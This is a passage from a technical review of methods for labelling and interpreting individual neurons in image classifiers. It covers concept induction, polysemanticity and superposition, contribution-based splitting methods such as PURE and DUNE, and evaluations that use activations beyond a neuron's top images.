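The paper also interprets the error margin as the chance that a detection is wrong. For neuron 62, labeled "buffet", 12.4% of non-buffet images produce an activation above a fifth of the maximum, and Dalal and colleagues conclude that at most about 12.4% of the neuron's detections are wrong. This confuses the false-alarm rate with the share of detections that are wrong. If one image in 100 shows a buffet and the neuron detects all of them, 10,000 images produce 100 hits and about 1,225 false alarms, so 92% of the detections are wrong.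 The paper's figure would be roughly right only if about half of all images showed buffets.

To check the margins, the group measured them again on 1,050 images from the ADE20K dataset, with object labels completed by online workers. At the same threshold, the share for "building and dome" fell from 45% to 6%, but the share for "buffet" rose from 12% to 26%. The share was significantly lower for 15 of 33 labels. A combined test showed a clear overall fall, but it included only labels that had each shown a significant fall, so it doesn't show that error margins from Google Images are safe upper limits in general.

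Requiring several neurons to be active together reduced false alarms. One skyscraper neuron was active for 55% of the non-target images. Four neurons were active together for only 13% of the non-target images, but were still active together for 81% of the skyscraper images.

Several different labels can also pass the test for the same neuron. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from concept induction with labels from CLIP-Dissect, which chooses from 20,000 common English words, and from the language model GPT-4. For neuron 3, the three methods produced "night table", "dresser" and "bedroom", and all three labels passed. The neuron may respond to bedrooms in general, or to something that most bedroom photographs share.

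Neuron 49 scored better with a different label. With "footboard, chain", it was active for 67% of the other images and recall was 89%. With GPT-4's label "bedroom", it was active for only 36% of the other images and recall was 96%. The comparison is approximate because each method's other images came from its own set of labels, but it suggests that some poor results reflect a badly chosen label, as with the pet neuron. Overall, GPT-4's labels passed for 27 neurons and CLIP-Dissect's for eight, although many of GPT-4's labels repeated scene names like "kitchen" and "living room".

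*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) changes the procedure by reserving 30% of the original images for testing instead of relying on an image search, so the test images resemble those used to label the neuron. It also excludes images with zero activation from the weak group. The label therefore describes what separates strong from weak activation, and the search for a label does not penalise a description that also fits many images that do not activate the neuron.

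*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) repeats the original group's procedure on another network and dataset. It uses InceptionV3, which is about a decade old, and ten scene categories from the SUN2012 dataset. Of 64 neurons, 32 had confirmed labels, and 29 of these passed the significance test. Six of the 32 had the label "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scene categories, so some neurons in a layer this close to the output may follow a class fairly directly.

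False alarms were as common as before. The non-target share ranged from 23% for a crosswalk neuron to 78% for a fence neuron. Sen Sarma and colleagues define this share as the proportion of a label's own images that activate a different neuron, which would make it a different measure from the one in the earlier papers. But their significance tests compare each neuron's activations on images of its own label with its activations on images of other labels. In that comparison, the fence neuron's mean activation was 2.96 for fences and 1.80 for everything else.

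## Can the distributions show that a neuron responds to several unrelated things?

A neuron with many false alarms may have too narrow a label, like the pet neuron in the previous section, or no single label may fit it. For example, some neurons in image networks are highly active for both poetry and dice. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Its class profile often has several high classes with nothing obvious in common. But a profile can't show that a neuron is polysemantic, because one feature can occur in many unrelated classes, and several features can occur together in one class. Newer methods therefore group the images that activate a neuron by their content, or by which earlier neurons cause the activation.

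### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than a layer has neurons. Each feature has a direction in the space of the layer's activations instead of a neuron of its own. The vector of activations for an image is then

a = Σ f_i · d_i, summed over the features i,

where f_i is the strength of feature i in the image and d_i is its direction. A neuron responds to every feature whose direction has a sizeable component along that neuron. A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m.

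Two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the next layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of a with the feature's direction and applying a ReLU. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, a is (0.5, 0.87), and both features are read at half their strength. The arrangement therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, such as poems and dice in photographs.

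Lawrence Chan's essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024), which mentions the poetry and dice neurons, stresses that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition only one explanation for it. A network may have fewer features than neurons and still spread each feature over several neurons. For example, it can compute the product of two inputs as

x · y = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

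A neuron that helps compute the first term is active when either x or y is large, so it looks polysemantic even though the layer represents only two quantities. Chan gives no example of polysemanticity without superposition in a real network, and thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

Alternatively, the features may only look unrelated. A reply to the essay gives the example of a neuron that tracks the entropy of a gas. Someone who doesn't know thermodynamics would see that the neuron is active when the gas is warm and when two gases mix, and conclude that it is polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that still gives superposition as the main explanation, likewise notes that a network's concepts need not have a natural human description.

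### Broad and narrow class profiles

The red neuron from an earlier section had a class mean of 1 + 37 · q(c), where q(c) is the share of a class's images that contain red. If 95% of fire engine images, 90% of strawberry images and 80% of lipstick images contain red, the class means are about 36, 34 and 31. A vehicle, a fruit and a cosmetic are then at the top of the profile, even though the neuron responds only to red.

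Real networks have neurons like this. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a palm tree neuron in a ResNet-50 that is highly relevant to the classes "thatch", "bell cote" and "swim trunk". The paper also describes a feature in another ResNet-50 for a mop-like texture, which helps the network recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. A more extensively trained version of that network had a separate feature for the Komondor.

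Conversely, a polysemantic neuron can have a narrow profile. For example, a neuron's activation might rise by 20 if an image contains a beak and by another 20 if it contains water. If 90% of duck images show a beak and 80% show water, the mean for ducks is 18 + 16 = 34. If ducks are the only birds in the probe dataset and no other class includes images with water, all other means are zero and the class selectivity index is 1. Adding parrots and rowing boats to the dataset would reveal two more classes with high means, perhaps 18 and 19.

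The full distribution for ducks contains a possible sign of two features, which is lost in the mean. If beaks and water occur independently, 72% of duck images have an activation of 40, 26% have 20, and 2% have zero. Two separate peaks above zero could therefore come from two features, or from one feature that appears either close up or far away. In real networks, the varying strength of each feature would probably blur the peaks together.

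A better test uses images from outside the classes that activate the neuron strongly. *What are polysemantic neurons?* discusses a neuron that responds to cats and cars. The two might share a property such as sleekness, but a neuron that detected sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets. The page reports that in experiments of this kind, such neurons were active only for cats and cars. This result rules out sleekness, but not other, untested properties that cats and cars share.

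### How related are the high classes?

Suppose a neuron has a class mean of 20 for Labradors, 18 for beagles, 19 for fire engines and 1 for each of the other 997 ImageNet classes. Its class selectivity index is 0.90. If the mean of 19 were for basset hounds instead of fire engines, the index and every other score discussed so far would be the same, because none of them depends on what the classes are. These scores therefore can't distinguish a neuron that responds to three dog breeds, which suggests one feature, from a neuron that responds to two breeds and fire engines, which suggests at least two.

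Telling these cases apart requires a measure of how related the classes are. A common one is based on WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of categories. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) defines the similarity of two classes as the inverse of the length of the shortest path between them in this hierarchy. By this measure, the classes in two common datasets form two main groups, animals and artificial objects, so the two dogs would be close together and the fire engine far away.

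Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, built WordNet distances into a score for single neurons. They took the 1% of ImageNet validation images that activate a neuron most and computed the share p_i of these images in each class i. The score is

LC = Σ p_i · p_j · exp(−d_ij² / 2σ²), summed over all pairs of classes,

where d_ij is the number of steps between two classes and σ, which they set to 1, determines how quickly relatedness fades with distance. The table compares three neurons whose top images come in equal parts from three classes. It assumes that dog breeds are 2 steps apart and unrelated classes 10.

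| Classes of the top images | Entropy (bits) | LC with σ = 1 | LC with σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dog breeds | 1.58 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Labrador, beagle, fire engine | 1.58 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Three unrelated classes | 1.58 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Entropy is the same for all three neurons. LC ranks them correctly, but the differences are small with σ = 1 because classes only two steps apart count as nearly unrelated.

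Dong and colleagues designed the score to measure how consistently a neuron responds to high-level concepts such as objects. They showed five volunteers 2,000 pairs of neurons from a VGG-16, and each volunteer agreed with the score's ranking on 84% to 89% of the pairs. But the score would fail as a measure of polysemanticity on neurons like the red one. A VGG-16 neuron for yellow objects scored 0.05 and a bird neuron scored 0.17, although both respond to something consistent.

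WordNet also misses some relations between classes. *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) gives the example of the rock beauty, a fish that lives on coral reefs. "Rock beauty" and "coral reef" are both ImageNet classes, and a neuron for coral could respond strongly to both although only one is an animal. The Labrador neuron may similarly respond to something that all three sets of photographs share, such as a paved street. Even when classes are related, a neuron could respond to a different feature in each, such as the faces of Labradors and the leads on beagles. An unexpected combination of classes is a reason to examine a neuron more closely, but the class labels alone aren't enough to determine what it responds to.

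### Clusters of the strongest patches

The Polysemanticity Index of Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, combines class labels with image content. They computed it for neurons in layer3 and layer4, the last two stages of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The images came from Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. For each neuron, the calculation has five steps:

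1. Collect the 50 image patches with the highest activations, and use CLIP to convert each into a vector of 512 numbers that represents its content.
2. Sort the vectors into two to five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places each vector in the cluster with the nearest centre. For each vector, compute (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its mean distance to its own cluster and b its mean distance to the nearest other cluster. The average is the separation score S, and the number of clusters with the highest S is kept.
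3. Compute the agreement Q between clusters and class labels, which is 2 · I/(H_class + H_cluster), where I is their mutual information and H is entropy.
4. Compare the centre of each cluster with 1,602 text prompts. The distinctness score D is the gap in similarity between the best and second-best prompt, averaged over the clusters.
5. Compare S, Q and D with the values from 20 randomised versions of the data, rescale each so that chance gives 0.5 and strong evidence gives nearly 1, and multiply the three.

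A neuron at chance level on all three scores has an index of 0.125. In layer4, the index separated real neurons from randomised ones with an AUC of 0.987 according to the paper's table, but 0.599 according to the paper's text. The median index in layer4 was higher than three quarters of the values in layer3. One high-scoring neuron, channel 1680, had 54% of its patches in a cluster of column-like structures and 46% in a cluster of foliage and textured backgrounds. Channel 1721, which responded to dog faces in various poses, had a lower score.

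The calibration of S is doubtful. To randomise the data, Gupta and Kumar rotate all 50 vectors together, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. The clusters should therefore be just as separate after the rotation, and S should be at chance level for every neuron. But the reported AUC for S alone is 1.000 in layer4, so either the randomisation differed from the description or the result is wrong.

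What the index measures is also a problem. D is higher when clusters are easy to name, but it doesn't compare their names, so two clusters that both clearly match "beagle" would score well. A neuron that responds to red, and whose top patches show fire engines and strawberries, would probably get a high index, because CLIP would separate the two objects, the clusters would match the classes, and both would have clear names. Q can also miss a neuron that responds to two features found in many classes. If its 50 patches come from 50 different classes, shuffling the clusters doesn't change Q, so Q stays at chance level however different the clusters are.

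To test whether the clusters affect a neuron's activation, Gupta and Kumar took ten high-scoring neurons from layer4 and replaced the most activating patch in an image with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 relative to the neuron's typical range. A patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it, as did a patch chosen for an unrelated neuron. Inserting the matching patch elsewhere in the image barely changed the activation at the original position.

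They take these results as evidence that the clusters represent features that activate the neuron. But if dogs and fire engines each activate a neuron independently, replacing a dog with a fire engine should keep its activation high, so the drop is hard to explain on this interpretation. Perhaps the patches from the other cluster activate the neuron only in their original surroundings, in which case the experiment shows that context matters but not that the neuron is polysemantic.

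The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original ranking of neurons.

### Tracing the activation back one layer

Another approach is to find out which neurons in the previous layer cause the activation. If a neuron responds to dogs and fire engines, different earlier neurons should be responsible in each case. The contribution of earlier neuron i to the activation of neuron k is approximately

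R_i = a_i · ∂a_k/∂a_i,

its own activation multiplied by how strongly a_k changes with it. If a_k is a weighted sum of the earlier activations, the derivative is simply the weight.

Suppose neuron k receives input from a neuron for floppy ears with weight 0.5, a neuron for ladders with weight 0.5 and a neuron for outdoor light with weight 0.1. These three neurons have activations of 4, 0 and 1 for a photograph of a dog, and 0, 4 and 1 for a photograph of a fire engine. Neuron k has an activation of 2.1 for both photographs, so its activation distributions can't distinguish the two causes. But the vectors of input contributions (weight times activation) are (2, 0, 0.1) for the dog and (0, 2, 0.1) for the fire engine, which are almost at right angles.

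In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) computed such contributions for neurons in the penultimate layer of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. For each neuron, they took the 100 ImageNet test images with the highest activations and used k-means to divide the contribution vectors into two clusters. Without changing the network, they treated each cluster as a "virtual neuron" and assigned new images to the cluster with the nearest centre.

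PURE split one neuron's images into clusters of lipstick and wild boar, and another's into printed letters and orcas. To check the clusters, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the region that activated the neuron and used CLIP to compare the crops. PURE's clusters were more distinct than clusters based on all activations in the layer, which also reflect irrelevant objects elsewhere in the image. They were nearly as distinct as clusters from DINOv2, a separate vision model applied directly to the crops.

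The method always produces two clusters, so a split alone doesn't mean that a neuron is polysemantic. The appendix of *PURE* measures how much more similar the crops are within clusters than between them. By this measure, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50 looked more polysemantic and most looked rather monosemantic. But there is no fixed cutoff, and *PURE* describes three of the appendix's five randomly chosen neurons as polysemantic.

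Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, start from classes instead of individual images. They studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They count a neuron as relevant to a class if it provides more than 3% of the layer's contribution to the class score in at least 75% of the class's training images. A neuron relevant to two or more classes is only a candidate for responding to several unrelated things, since the classes may share a feature.

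For each candidate, they average the contributions from the previous layer over the images of each class and compute the cosine similarity of the two averages. They count the neuron as polysemantic for those classes if the similarity is below 0.5. Channel 1660, which is relevant to digital clocks and cauliflowers, had a similarity of 0.47, so it would not have qualified with a cutoff of 0.45. They chose the cutoff by hand, after checking that almost all pairs of classes below it were far apart in WordNet.

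They then replace the neuron with three copies. In the example above, the dog copy keeps the weights for ears and light, the fire engine copy keeps those for ladders and light, and the third keeps only the weight for light. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives the original activation, because the subtraction removes the light that was counted twice. The copies separated the two classes well but not completely. On validation images of the first class, the matching copy had on average 114% of the original activation and the other copy had −9%. For the second class, the values were 125% and −21%.

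The 2026 method *DUNE* needs no class labels and determines the number of clusters from the data. It takes the image positions where a neuron is most active, computes how much each earlier neuron contributes at each position, and scales each position's vector of contributions to length 1 so that only their relative sizes matter. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then finds dense groups of these vectors and leaves out ambiguous ones.

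Each cluster becomes a subunit with its own share of the neuron's weights. If an earlier neuron contributes clearly more to some clusters than to others, only the subunits for those clusters share its weight, in equal parts. Otherwise, all subunits share it equally. In the example, the dog subunit gets the ear weight of 0.5, the fire engine subunit gets the ladder weight of 0.5, and they split the light weight equally, 0.05 each. For the dog photograph, the subunits give 2.05 and 0.05, which add up to the original 2.1. The sum equals the original value for every image, so the rest of the network receives the same input as before.

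The main test used ImageNet as the probe dataset for DINOv2, a model trained on images without class labels. The coherence score measures how similar a unit's top images are in the model's representation. The prediction score measures how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across all probe images, including weak activations.

| | Original neurons | DUNE subunits |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence score | 36.2 | 64.9 |
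| Prediction score | 10.5 | 34.1 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of features for a whole layer, reached a coherence of at most 56.9 and in most cases lowered accuracy. When three vision-language models judged the top images instead, *DUNE* ranked second to a simpler method that factorises the activations but lowers accuracy to 78.3%.

These gains suggest that many of the original neurons mixed features. The parts' weights add up exactly to the original neuron's weights, but this is not evidence of mixing, because any neuron's weights can be divided that way. Greater coherence also doesn't prove that a particular neuron was polysemantic, since dividing a dog neuron's images into left-facing and right-facing dogs would also make each group more uniform.

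All three methods can mistake a neuron that responds to one feature for a polysemantic one. For example, a neuron for dog heads may receive input from one earlier neuron for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. The contributions from these earlier neurons would then form two clusters, even though most people would say that the dog-head neuron responds to one feature. The methods can also miss a polysemantic neuron if its features depend on the same earlier neurons.

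### Do the methods agree?

The methods use different definitions of polysemanticity, so they can disagree about the same neuron.

| Method | Images examined | Evidence for several features |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemanticity Index | 50 strongest patches | Separate clusters in CLIP that match class labels and have clear names |
| PURE | 100 strongest images | Separate clusters of contributions from the previous layer |
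| Channel disentangling | Training images of the relevant classes | Two classes with different average contributions |
| DUNE | Strongest positions in images | Two or more dense clusters of contributions |

Image content and contributions can lead to different conclusions about a neuron. In *PURE*, neuron 271 of ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both dog ears and toy windmills. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, although the neuron appears to respond to the same feature in both. *PURE* asks whether the aim should be to separate images that look different to people or images that the network processes differently. A similar problem arises in language models, where *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that neurons flagged as polysemantic mostly respond to one word form regardless of its meaning.

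It is still unclear whether class labels and open-vocabulary concepts (free text descriptions) lead to the same conclusion about a neuron. Gupta and Kumar come closest to comparing them. In layer4, agreement with class labels separated real neurons from randomised ones with an AUC of 0.934, and distinctness of the text descriptions did so with an AUC of 0.874. In layer3 the values were 0.890 and 0.820. Both kinds of evidence therefore differ from chance for most neurons, but Gupta and Kumar don't report how often the two agree about a particular neuron.

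There are good reasons to expect class labels and text descriptions to give different results. Text descriptions can distinguish dog faces from dog legs when both come from beagle photographs, but class labels can't. The descriptions are also unreliable. Replacing CLIP's text encoder with another one produced distinctness scores that correlated with the original scores at only 0.21 across 200 neurons.

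Estimates of how common polysemantic neurons are depend on the network as well as the definition. The SemanticLens paper found several in VGG-16 and reports that wider, more accurate networks tend to have more monosemantic neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* found that the share of monosemantic neurons rises with model size only among neurons that have counterparts in other models, and falls among the rest. All the methods in the table except channel disentangling select images by activation strength, so they can miss a feature that activates a neuron only moderately.

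## Are the strongest activations enough to say what a neuron responds to?

The strongest activations are usually not enough. In a ResNet-50, the 100 images that activate a neuron most account for only about 1.5% of its effect on the network's predictions, and images with weaker activations often show something else. Most neuron labels are still based on very few images. CLIP-Dissect uses a neuron's top 100, and MILAN, which writes captions for neurons, uses the top 15. Network Dissection uses the highest 0.5% of activations, counting each position in a feature map separately. Top-60 precision is also limited because it covers only the 60 strongest activations.

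One reason to focus on strong activations is that they are easier to interpret than weak ones, which may come from a faint match or from several small matches added up. Ji and colleagues argue that labels for low activation ranges can be ambiguous, and they use only strong activations in their own method. Whether strong activations are enough depends on how much the rest of the distribution affects the network's output and whether it reflects the same feature.

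### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set the neurons of a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and measured how the predictions changed on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They define a neuron's impact on one image as

I = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2.

ΔAcc is the change in correctness (1 if the prediction is right only with the neuron, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise) divided by the number of images the full network classifies correctly. ΔL is the loss with the neuron minus the loss without it, divided by the total loss over all images. A positive impact means the neuron helps. If the network gets 38,000 images right and has an average loss of 1, one changed prediction counts as much as a change of 1.3 in an image's loss, so images on the border between two classes have a large influence.

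They then rank the images by the neuron's activation and compute the share of the total impact that comes from the top fraction β:

TI(β) = (sum of |I| over the top fraction β) / (sum of |I| over all images).

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The table splits the averages for the network's first layer and last stage into bands.

| Images, ranked by activation | Share of impact, conv1 | Share of impact, layer4 |
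|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Next 1.8% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Next 8% | 9.7% | 25.8% |
| Next 40% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Bottom half | 44.8% | 15.5% |

In layer4, each of the top 100 images has about ten times the average impact, but there are so few of them that they make up only a small share of the total. In conv1, the impact is spread almost evenly over the whole range.

Labels from the top images could still be right. ImageNet has 118 dog-breed classes, with 5,900 validation images in total. A neuron that detected dogs perfectly would have nearly all its impact outside the top 100 images, but "dog" would be the right label.

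Ablating to zero probably also inflates the impact of weak activations. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.4 for every image. Its activation gives no information about the image, but the later layers were trained with this constant as input, so removing it changes the loss on every image. The neuron's impact would then be spread over the whole range. Replacing each activation with the neuron's mean would avoid this, because it leaves the constant in place.

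### What the weaker images show

Looking at images further down the ranking gives more direct evidence. *CLIP-Dissect* includes a small check of this kind on its own labels.

The method uses CLIP to compute how well each word on its list fits each probe image, and then gives the neuron the word with the highest score,

score(t) = Σ log(1 + w_i · (p(t | x_i) − 1)) − log p(t), summed over the images x_i.

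Here p(t | x_i) is the probability that CLIP assigns to word t for the image, and p(t) measures how well the word fits the top images of the layer's neurons in general. Subtracting the logarithm of p(t) penalises words that would fit almost any neuron. The weight w_i falls from 0.998 for the image with the strongest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. On the ImageNet validation set, 49,900 of the 50,000 images therefore have no direct influence on how well a word fits.

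A test on the output layer of ResNet-50, where each neuron's correct class is known, supports this choice. With the 1,000 class names as the word list, the score found the right class for 95% of the neurons. Cosine similarity between the words' CLIP scores and all of the neuron's activations found it for 16%. But output neurons have a class by design, so the test doesn't show that top images are as informative in hidden layers. It also doesn't show that weak activations are useless, since there are better ways to use them than cosine similarity.

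*CLIP-Dissect* checked the labels of the most interpretable neurons in two layers each of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It compared each label with images sampled at random from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of the neuron's activations. The labels matched the images from the top 0.1% quite well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours fit these wider samples better than labels for objects did.

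Some of this drift is unavoidable. In the ImageNet validation set, the top 0.1% is 50 images, the size of one class, and the top 5% is 2,500 images, the size of fifty classes. For a perfect school bus detector, only the top 50 images would show school buses, and the rest would show other things with activations near zero. Ranks alone can't distinguish this harmless case from a neuron that still activates strongly for unrelated images. The check was also visual and produced no score. However, it used the neurons with the best labels, so a random sample of neurons would probably drift sooner.

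### A neuron as a weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng replace the single label with a formula that is meant to predict the neuron's activation for any image:

a(x) ≈ w₁ · P(c₁ | x) + w₂ · P(c₂ | x) + …,

where P(c | x) is the probability that image x shows concept c. For neuron 136 in layer4 of ResNet-50, the sum begins with 2.78 · snowmobile + 2.60 · ski + 1.97 · sled. An image that certainly shows skis and a sled but no snowmobile gets 2.60 + 1.97 = 4.57 from these terms.

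They find the concepts and weights as follows:

1. Estimate P(c | x) for every probe image and every concept. One version uses the class labels and the broader WordNet categories above them. The other uses about 8,400 concepts and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. SigLIP suits the task because it rates each concept separately, so "dog" and "snow" can both get a high probability for the same photograph.
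2. On 70% of the images, fit weights that minimise the squared error over all activations, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. Build a short formula by testing the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and adding the one that improves the prediction most. Stop at ten concepts, or when the correlation with the real activations on another 10% of the images rises by less than 0.02.
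4. Test the formula on the remaining 20%.

With SigLIP, formulas for layer4 average 4.7 concepts. In the test, a different SigLIP model estimates the probabilities. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. A single label from another method counts as a formula with one concept. The table gives average scores for neurons in the second-to-last layer.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum, class labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP |
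|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-100) | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

On ResNet-50, Network Dissection scored 0.12 and MILAN scored 0.09. A correlation of 0.19 means the label accounts for less than 4% of the variance in the neuron's activations. The weighted sum accounts for about 14%.

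Labels that look good on the top images can therefore predict very little. Two evaluators compared CLIP-Dissect's labels for ResNet-50 with the ten images that activated each neuron most strongly. With "yes" counted as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5, the average score was 0.70 in layer4 and 0.67 in layer1, but the correlations were 0.19 and 0.07. The layer1 correlation is low partly because the test bases its predictions on the content of the whole image, while an early neuron may respond to a patch of colour in one corner.

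Using related SigLIP models to write and test the formulas could favour the weighted sum. With a CLIP model as the tester, the weighted sum's score on ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, which was still higher than the 0.17 for CLIP-Dissect's labels.

The advantage could come from using more concepts per neuron rather than from fitting the full range. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with one concept per neuron. On ResNet-50, the SigLIP version scored 0.24 against 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, so nearly three quarters of its advantage had come from the extra concepts. The version with class labels scored 0.18, slightly below CLIP-Dissect. On ViT-B/16, both versions kept a clear lead, with 0.30 and 0.27 against 0.19. Fitting the full range seems to help on the transformer even with a single concept, but the remaining lead on ResNet-50 could also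 come from SigLIP being a better model than CLIP.

Oikarinen and Weng also put the predicted activations into the network in place of the real ones. Their ablation score is

α = 1 − (total change in loss with predicted activations) / (total change in loss with the mean activation),

where both totals add up absolute changes over all test images. Using the mean for every image gives 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. The weighted sum with SigLIP scored 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect 0.022. By this measure, even the best descriptions are barely better than a constant.

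The ablation scores look worse than the correlations mainly because of how the two are related. If the change in loss is proportional to the size of the prediction error, a correlation of ρ gives

α ≈ 1 − √(1 − ρ²),

which is 0.074 for ρ = 0.377, almost exactly the measured value. Even a correlation of 0.8 would give only 0.4. Oikarinen and Weng found such a roughly quadratic relationship across all the methods. The low scores could mean that the descriptions are poor, that the SigLIP model judges images badly, or that the neurons have no simple description. They believe that the last of these explains a large part.

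### Different concepts at different activation levels

A neuron's strongest images can also be misleading when a different feature dominates at moderate activations. Oikarinen and Weng divided the range from zero to a neuron's maximum into eight equal intervals and plotted which classes the images in each interval came from. For neuron 136, the top intervals contain mostly snow and skiing classes, while lower intervals contain many dog-like animals, which methods that use only the top images miss. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout, but to different kinds of birds at different levels.

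The plot for neuron 136 could reflect a single feature, snow, rather than two unrelated ones. Huskies and other northern dogs often appear in snow, which could activate the neuron even when a dog in the foreground covers part of it. One could test this by comparing photographs of the same breeds in snow and indoors, since a neuron that responds to dogs as such should be active for both.

Researchers have found that different concepts can occupy different ranges of one neuron's activation in language models, so that a moderate value points to one concept and a high value to another. If this happens in an image classifier, picking out the class in the middle takes both a lower and an upper limit, because any single threshold low enough to include it also admits the class at the top. The evidence for image networks is thinner, consisting of examples like neuron 136 and of methods that fit a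 separate label to each range. It doesn't establish how well the ranges of different classes separate in a typical neuron.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) is the main work on fitting such labels. It extends a method that describes a neuron's highest activations with a logical formula, such as "cat OR dog". The extension divides the activations into five ranges and finds a formula of up to three concepts for each. Moving the threshold changed the formulas, and those for the lowest and highest activations contained different kinds of concept. Oikarinen and Weng object that explanations with up to 15 concepts per neuron are hard to understand.

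Different labels for lower ranges would matter little if the network ignored the activations in those ranges. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis, tests whether it does by masking one range at a time and measuring how much the predictions change. Masking the narrow top range changed the predictions about as much as masking each of the other ranges, whereas it should have had the largest effect if the network recognised concepts by the highest activations alone. This agrees with the Top Impact results, but a lower range may contain many more activations than the top one, in which case each activation in it would matter less.

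However, not every range has a meaningful label. The thesis found that some ranges got nearly the same label in most neurons, usually a combination of colours and backgrounds such as "Sky OR Blue". It compared these labels with those from networks with random weights, and called the activations in these ranges unspecialised, meaning that they can't be linked to a specific behaviour and matter less than the others. A label fitted to a low range can therefore describe what is common in the probe dataset instead of what the neuron has learned to respond to. A simple check is to compare the label with those of other neurons in the same layer.

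### Using the distribution to choose the images

Ji and colleagues use the full distribution for a different purpose, to decide which neurons deserve a label at all. Their method, Select–Hypothesize–Verify, computes

ratio = (99th percentile of activations) / (median activation)

for each neuron in the second-to-last layer. A neuron with a median of 0.2 and a 99th percentile of 3 has a ratio of 15 and passes their threshold of 10. With a median of 0.5, the ratio would be 6, and they would treat the neuron as having no clear preference. Its strongest images may then be only slightly above its usual level and have little in common.

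For neurons that pass, they take the 20 strongest images, crop each to the region that activates the neuron most, and cluster the crops. They then use CLIP to find the two best-fitting concepts for each cluster. To test a concept, they prompt an image generator with it and measure the activation rate, which is the share of generated images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probe images do.

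Testing a description on generated images can reveal errors that the top images don't. For neuron 162 of a ResNet-18, the images that activated it most strongly suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for generated images of small round beards and 98% for those of curly dense coats.

On ResNet-50, the concepts from the full method had a mean activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. Ji and colleagues therefore claim that their concepts activate their neurons about 1.5 times as often as those of the previous best method. But the comparison is unequal because they discard every concept whose activation rate is below the mean and then report the mean of the rest. If four concepts have rates of 20%, 60%, 90% and 90%, dropping the first two raises the mean from 65% to 90% without improving any label. Without this step, their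 method reached 72.9%, about 1.26 times CLIP-Dissect's rate. A fair comparison would use this figure or filter CLIP-Dissect's labels in the same way.

The contribution of the activation ratio is also hard to judge. Leaving out the selection step lowered the activation rate from 86.3% to 77.9%, but raising the threshold from 4 to 12 changed it by less than one percentage point. Like the class selectivity index, the ratio has the weakness that adding a constant to every activation lowers it. It also excludes neurons that are strongly active on more than half of the images, although these can carry up to one bit of information about the class.

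Generated images probably activate the neuron more readily than real photographs do. Only 1% of the probe images exceed the threshold, so if a concept appears in a share s of them, its recall on the probe images is at most 0.01/s. Dogs make up 11.8% of ImageNet's validation images, so their limit is 8.5%. If generated dogs exceeded the threshold 86% of the time, they would have to be much more typical than the dogs in the dataset. Ji and colleagues also test only images of the proposed concept, so a high activation rate can't rule out that the neuron responds equally strongly to something else.

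### Asking people about the whole range

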